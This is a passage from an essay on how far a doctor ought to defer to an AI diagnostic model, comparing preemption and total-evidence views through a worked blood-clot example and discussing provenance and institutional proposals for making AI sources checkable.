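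That argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that models really play the role of an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) holds that AI systems can't have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate their predictions. This may be partly right if expertise includes understanding a subject and taking responsibility for a judgement. But how much weight an answer deserves depends on how likely it is to be right and on what the listener already knows, so the functional view is enough to decide that.

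### Replacing one's own reasons

Suppose the model does count as an authority for the GP. On the view Lange calls AI preemptionism, its verdict should replace her own reasons for and against the diagnosis. On the alternative, total-evidence view, she should add the verdict to those reasons.

The argument for replacement, which Lange traces to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, is based on track records. If a source is right more often than you are, you will do best by following it, and any compromise with your own opinion will lower your accuracy. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses right and a doctor gets 750 right, with independent errors, they will disagree in 300 cases. The model will be right in 225 of these and the doctor in 75.

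| How she settles the 300 disagreements | Right diagnoses in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Follows her own opinion | 750 |
| Tosses a coin | 825 |
| Follows the model | 900 |
| Follows the model except in 40 cases where she has a test result it lacked, and is right in 30 of them | 920 |

The first three rows support replacement. A doctor who sometimes overrules the model, with no way to tell when she should, does worse than one who always follows it. The last row shows that she can do better than the model if she can recognise the cases where she has relevant knowledge that the model lacks.

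Lange has three objections to replacement. Even a good authority can miss a reason that a less expert person has, and users impressed by a model's record may assume that it has already considered everything. People can also get stuck with a bad authority, and this is harder to notice when a system shows no hesitation or inconsistency. And a doctor who replaces her reasons with an unexplained verdict no longer understands why she believes the diagnosis. The point about hesitation is too strong for current language models, which sometimes hedge, decline to answer or contradict themselves. The other points apply well enough.

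Replacement might also weaken the skill it depends on. A GP who stops forming her own opinion will eventually be unable to recognise the 40 cases. Lange thinks a total-evidence view helps here because it requires the GP to stay involved. It also gives a reason for human oversight separate from blame or rights, which is that the person overseeing the model may have evidence the model lacks.

### A worked diagnosis

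How much should a model's answer change a doctor's mind? Suppose she thinks a breathless patient has a 30 per cent chance of having a blood clot in the lung, and a model answers yes when asked whether he has one. In tests, the model answered yes for 90 per cent of patients with a clot and no for 90 per cent of patients without one.

If 1,000 patients were like him, 300 would have a clot and 700 would not. The model would answer yes for 270 of the 300 and for 70 of the 700. Of these 340 patients, 270 have a clot, so the chance is

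(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 = 0.79

or 79 per cent. If the model had answered no, the chance would have fallen to about 5 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the model's error rates are the same among patients she would put at 30 per cent as among patients in general. That assumption fails if she and the model both rely on the same misleading record. Suppose his notes mention an earlier clot, which is partly why she said 30 per cent, and the model tends to answer yes when it reads such an entry. Among patients like him, it might answer yes for 95 per cent of those with a clot and 40 per cent of those without. It can still be right 90 per cent of the time overall, because few patients have such an entry.

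| Among 1,000 patients like him | Yes, with a clot (of 300) | Yes, without a clot (of 700) | Chance of a clot after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence, model right 90 per cent of the time | 270 | 70 | 79 per cent |
| Independent evidence, model right 80 per cent of the time | 240 | 140 | 63 per cent |
| Model leans on the same entry | 285 | 280 | 50 per cent |
| Model answers yes whenever it sees the entry | 300 | 700 | 30 per cent |

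In the last row, the model's answer should not change her estimate, because it only repeats information she had already taken into account. If she then finds out that the entry belongs to another patient, she should lower her estimate to below 30 per cent, even though the model's answer had seemed to agree with hers.

The example shows a problem with a simple form of replacement, in which she discards her own estimate and keeps only the verdict of a model that is "right 90 per cent of the time". She may then become 90 per cent confident that the patient has a clot. That would be correct if half of such patients had one, but if only 1 per cent did, a yes from the model would be right about 8 per cent of the time. A defender of replacement can answer that she needs to know how common the disease is to interpret the model's record, so this isn't one of the reasons she should discard. That is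 fair, but once she considers how common clots are among patients like this one, she is using much of the information behind her own estimate of 30 per cent.

Adding also has a typical mistake, counting the same evidence twice. In the third row, a doctor who assumes independence will put the probability at 79 per cent when she should put it at 50. She can check for this by deleting the entry and asking the model again. If the answer changes to no, it depended on the entry, and she would learn more by calling the hospital that wrote the entry than by asking another model.

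The two views agree when the model's answer already takes into account everything she knows. If its probability of 79 per cent were well calibrated and based on the same notes and examination, her own reasons would not change the figure. The views differ when she has evidence that the model hasn't used. Most patients have little medical evidence to add, but they know facts about themselves. If the man with the sore back has kidney disease, he should tell the model and ask again, rather than try to work out how much it matters.

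### When to withhold deference

Lange turns the total-evidence view into a rule. The doctor should defer to a system that has earned authority unless one of four conditions gives her a reason to withhold or reconsider deference. The examples use the patient with the possible clot.

| Lange's condition | What it might look like here |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the system's validated domain | The patient is pregnant, and the tests included no pregnant women |
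| Evidence suggests bias or recurring errors | An audit finds too many false alarms in patients with an earlier clot |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | A lung specialist thinks it is pneumonia |
| She has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | She has just seen a normal scan that isn't in his notes |

These exceptions are sensible and short enough for a hospital to print on a card. But "otherwise defer" comes closer to replacing the doctor's judgment than Lange's description suggests. A doctor who meets none of the four conditions adopts the verdict, and her own 30 per cent is ignored. The rule also omits shared evidence. The misleading entry would count as a recurring error only after somebody noticed the pattern, and until then she would have to defer.

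Even if she defers to the model on the diagnosis, she still has to decide what to do. When the probability of a clot is 79 per cent, about one patient in five has no clot, and drugs that prevent clotting can cause dangerous bleeding. She might order a scan first if he is stable and one is available within the hour, but start treatment at once if he is getting worse.

Most of what a language model writes has no single accuracy figure, such as 90 per cent. The parts of a three-paragraph management plan, unlike a yes-or-no answer, may deserve different weight. A hospital can measure the model's error rates on a few common and important questions and give its doctors the results, but for everything else they have only a rough idea of the model's record. Physicians in trials often didn't use good advice from models, so doctors may need reminding to give an answer more weight as well as less.

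Lange expects few current AI systems to meet the requirements for authority, which include sustained accuracy, ongoing checks and a way for users to notice when an exception applies. Narrow systems for reading medical images come closest. A general chatbot's answers could still deserve weight on particular questions, since a source doesn't have to be an authority for its answer to count as evidence.

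### Who would have to act

The doctor can't find out by herself whether two sources share a record, or whether last week's update changed the error rate. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose institutions and technical standards that would make such facts easier to discover. They are particularly concerned with AI systems that gather information from one another. As with the misleading entry, but on a larger scale, several systems could repeat one false claim until it seemed to have many independent sources.

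Their main technical proposal is provenance, a record of where information came from and what happened to it along the way. Each AI system would carry credentials that identify its developer, version and main training data. Cryptographic signatures would show who produced a document and with what tools, and systems would log their queries to one another and how they produced their replies. The social proposals include "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-vetted text, and publicly agreed limits on AI errors in fields such as medicine and law.

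Marchal and colleagues name who would run some of these schemes, such as libraries and universities for the sanctuaries. For the other schemes, we can infer who would run them from who controls the systems.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | What the GP could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials for AI systems | Developers, using a common standard | Whether this is the version her hospital tested |
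| Signed provenance | Developers, publishers and makers of patient-record software | Whether two agreeing sources go back to one entry |
| Logs of exchanges between systems | Developers and hospitals | Where an error entered the answer |
| Knowledge sanctuaries | Libraries, universities and their funders | What a vetted source contains on the same question |
| Limits on errors in medicine and law | Public authorities, with experts and community representatives | Whether the system is good enough for this use |
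| Public logs of updates and retractions | Developers | Whether an answer she relied on has since proved false |

Provenance can show that an entry came from a particular hospital on a particular day, but not that the entry is true. A valid signature may even make a mistake look more convincing. Detailed logs also put privacy at risk, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge, and in medicine the logs would contain patients' records. A vetted collection is useful only while somebody keeps it up to date, since outdated guidelines are already a common source of wrong answers.

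The limits on errors are the hardest part to agree on because they require deciding how much harm is acceptable and who bears it. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, which sells such systems, write that the legitimacy of these rules might depend on broad public participation rather than on directives from developers. That would take years, but a hospital can get some of the benefit sooner if its contracts require the seller to announce every update in advance, keep the tested version available until the hospital has repeated its tests, and show which entries in a patient's notes the model used.
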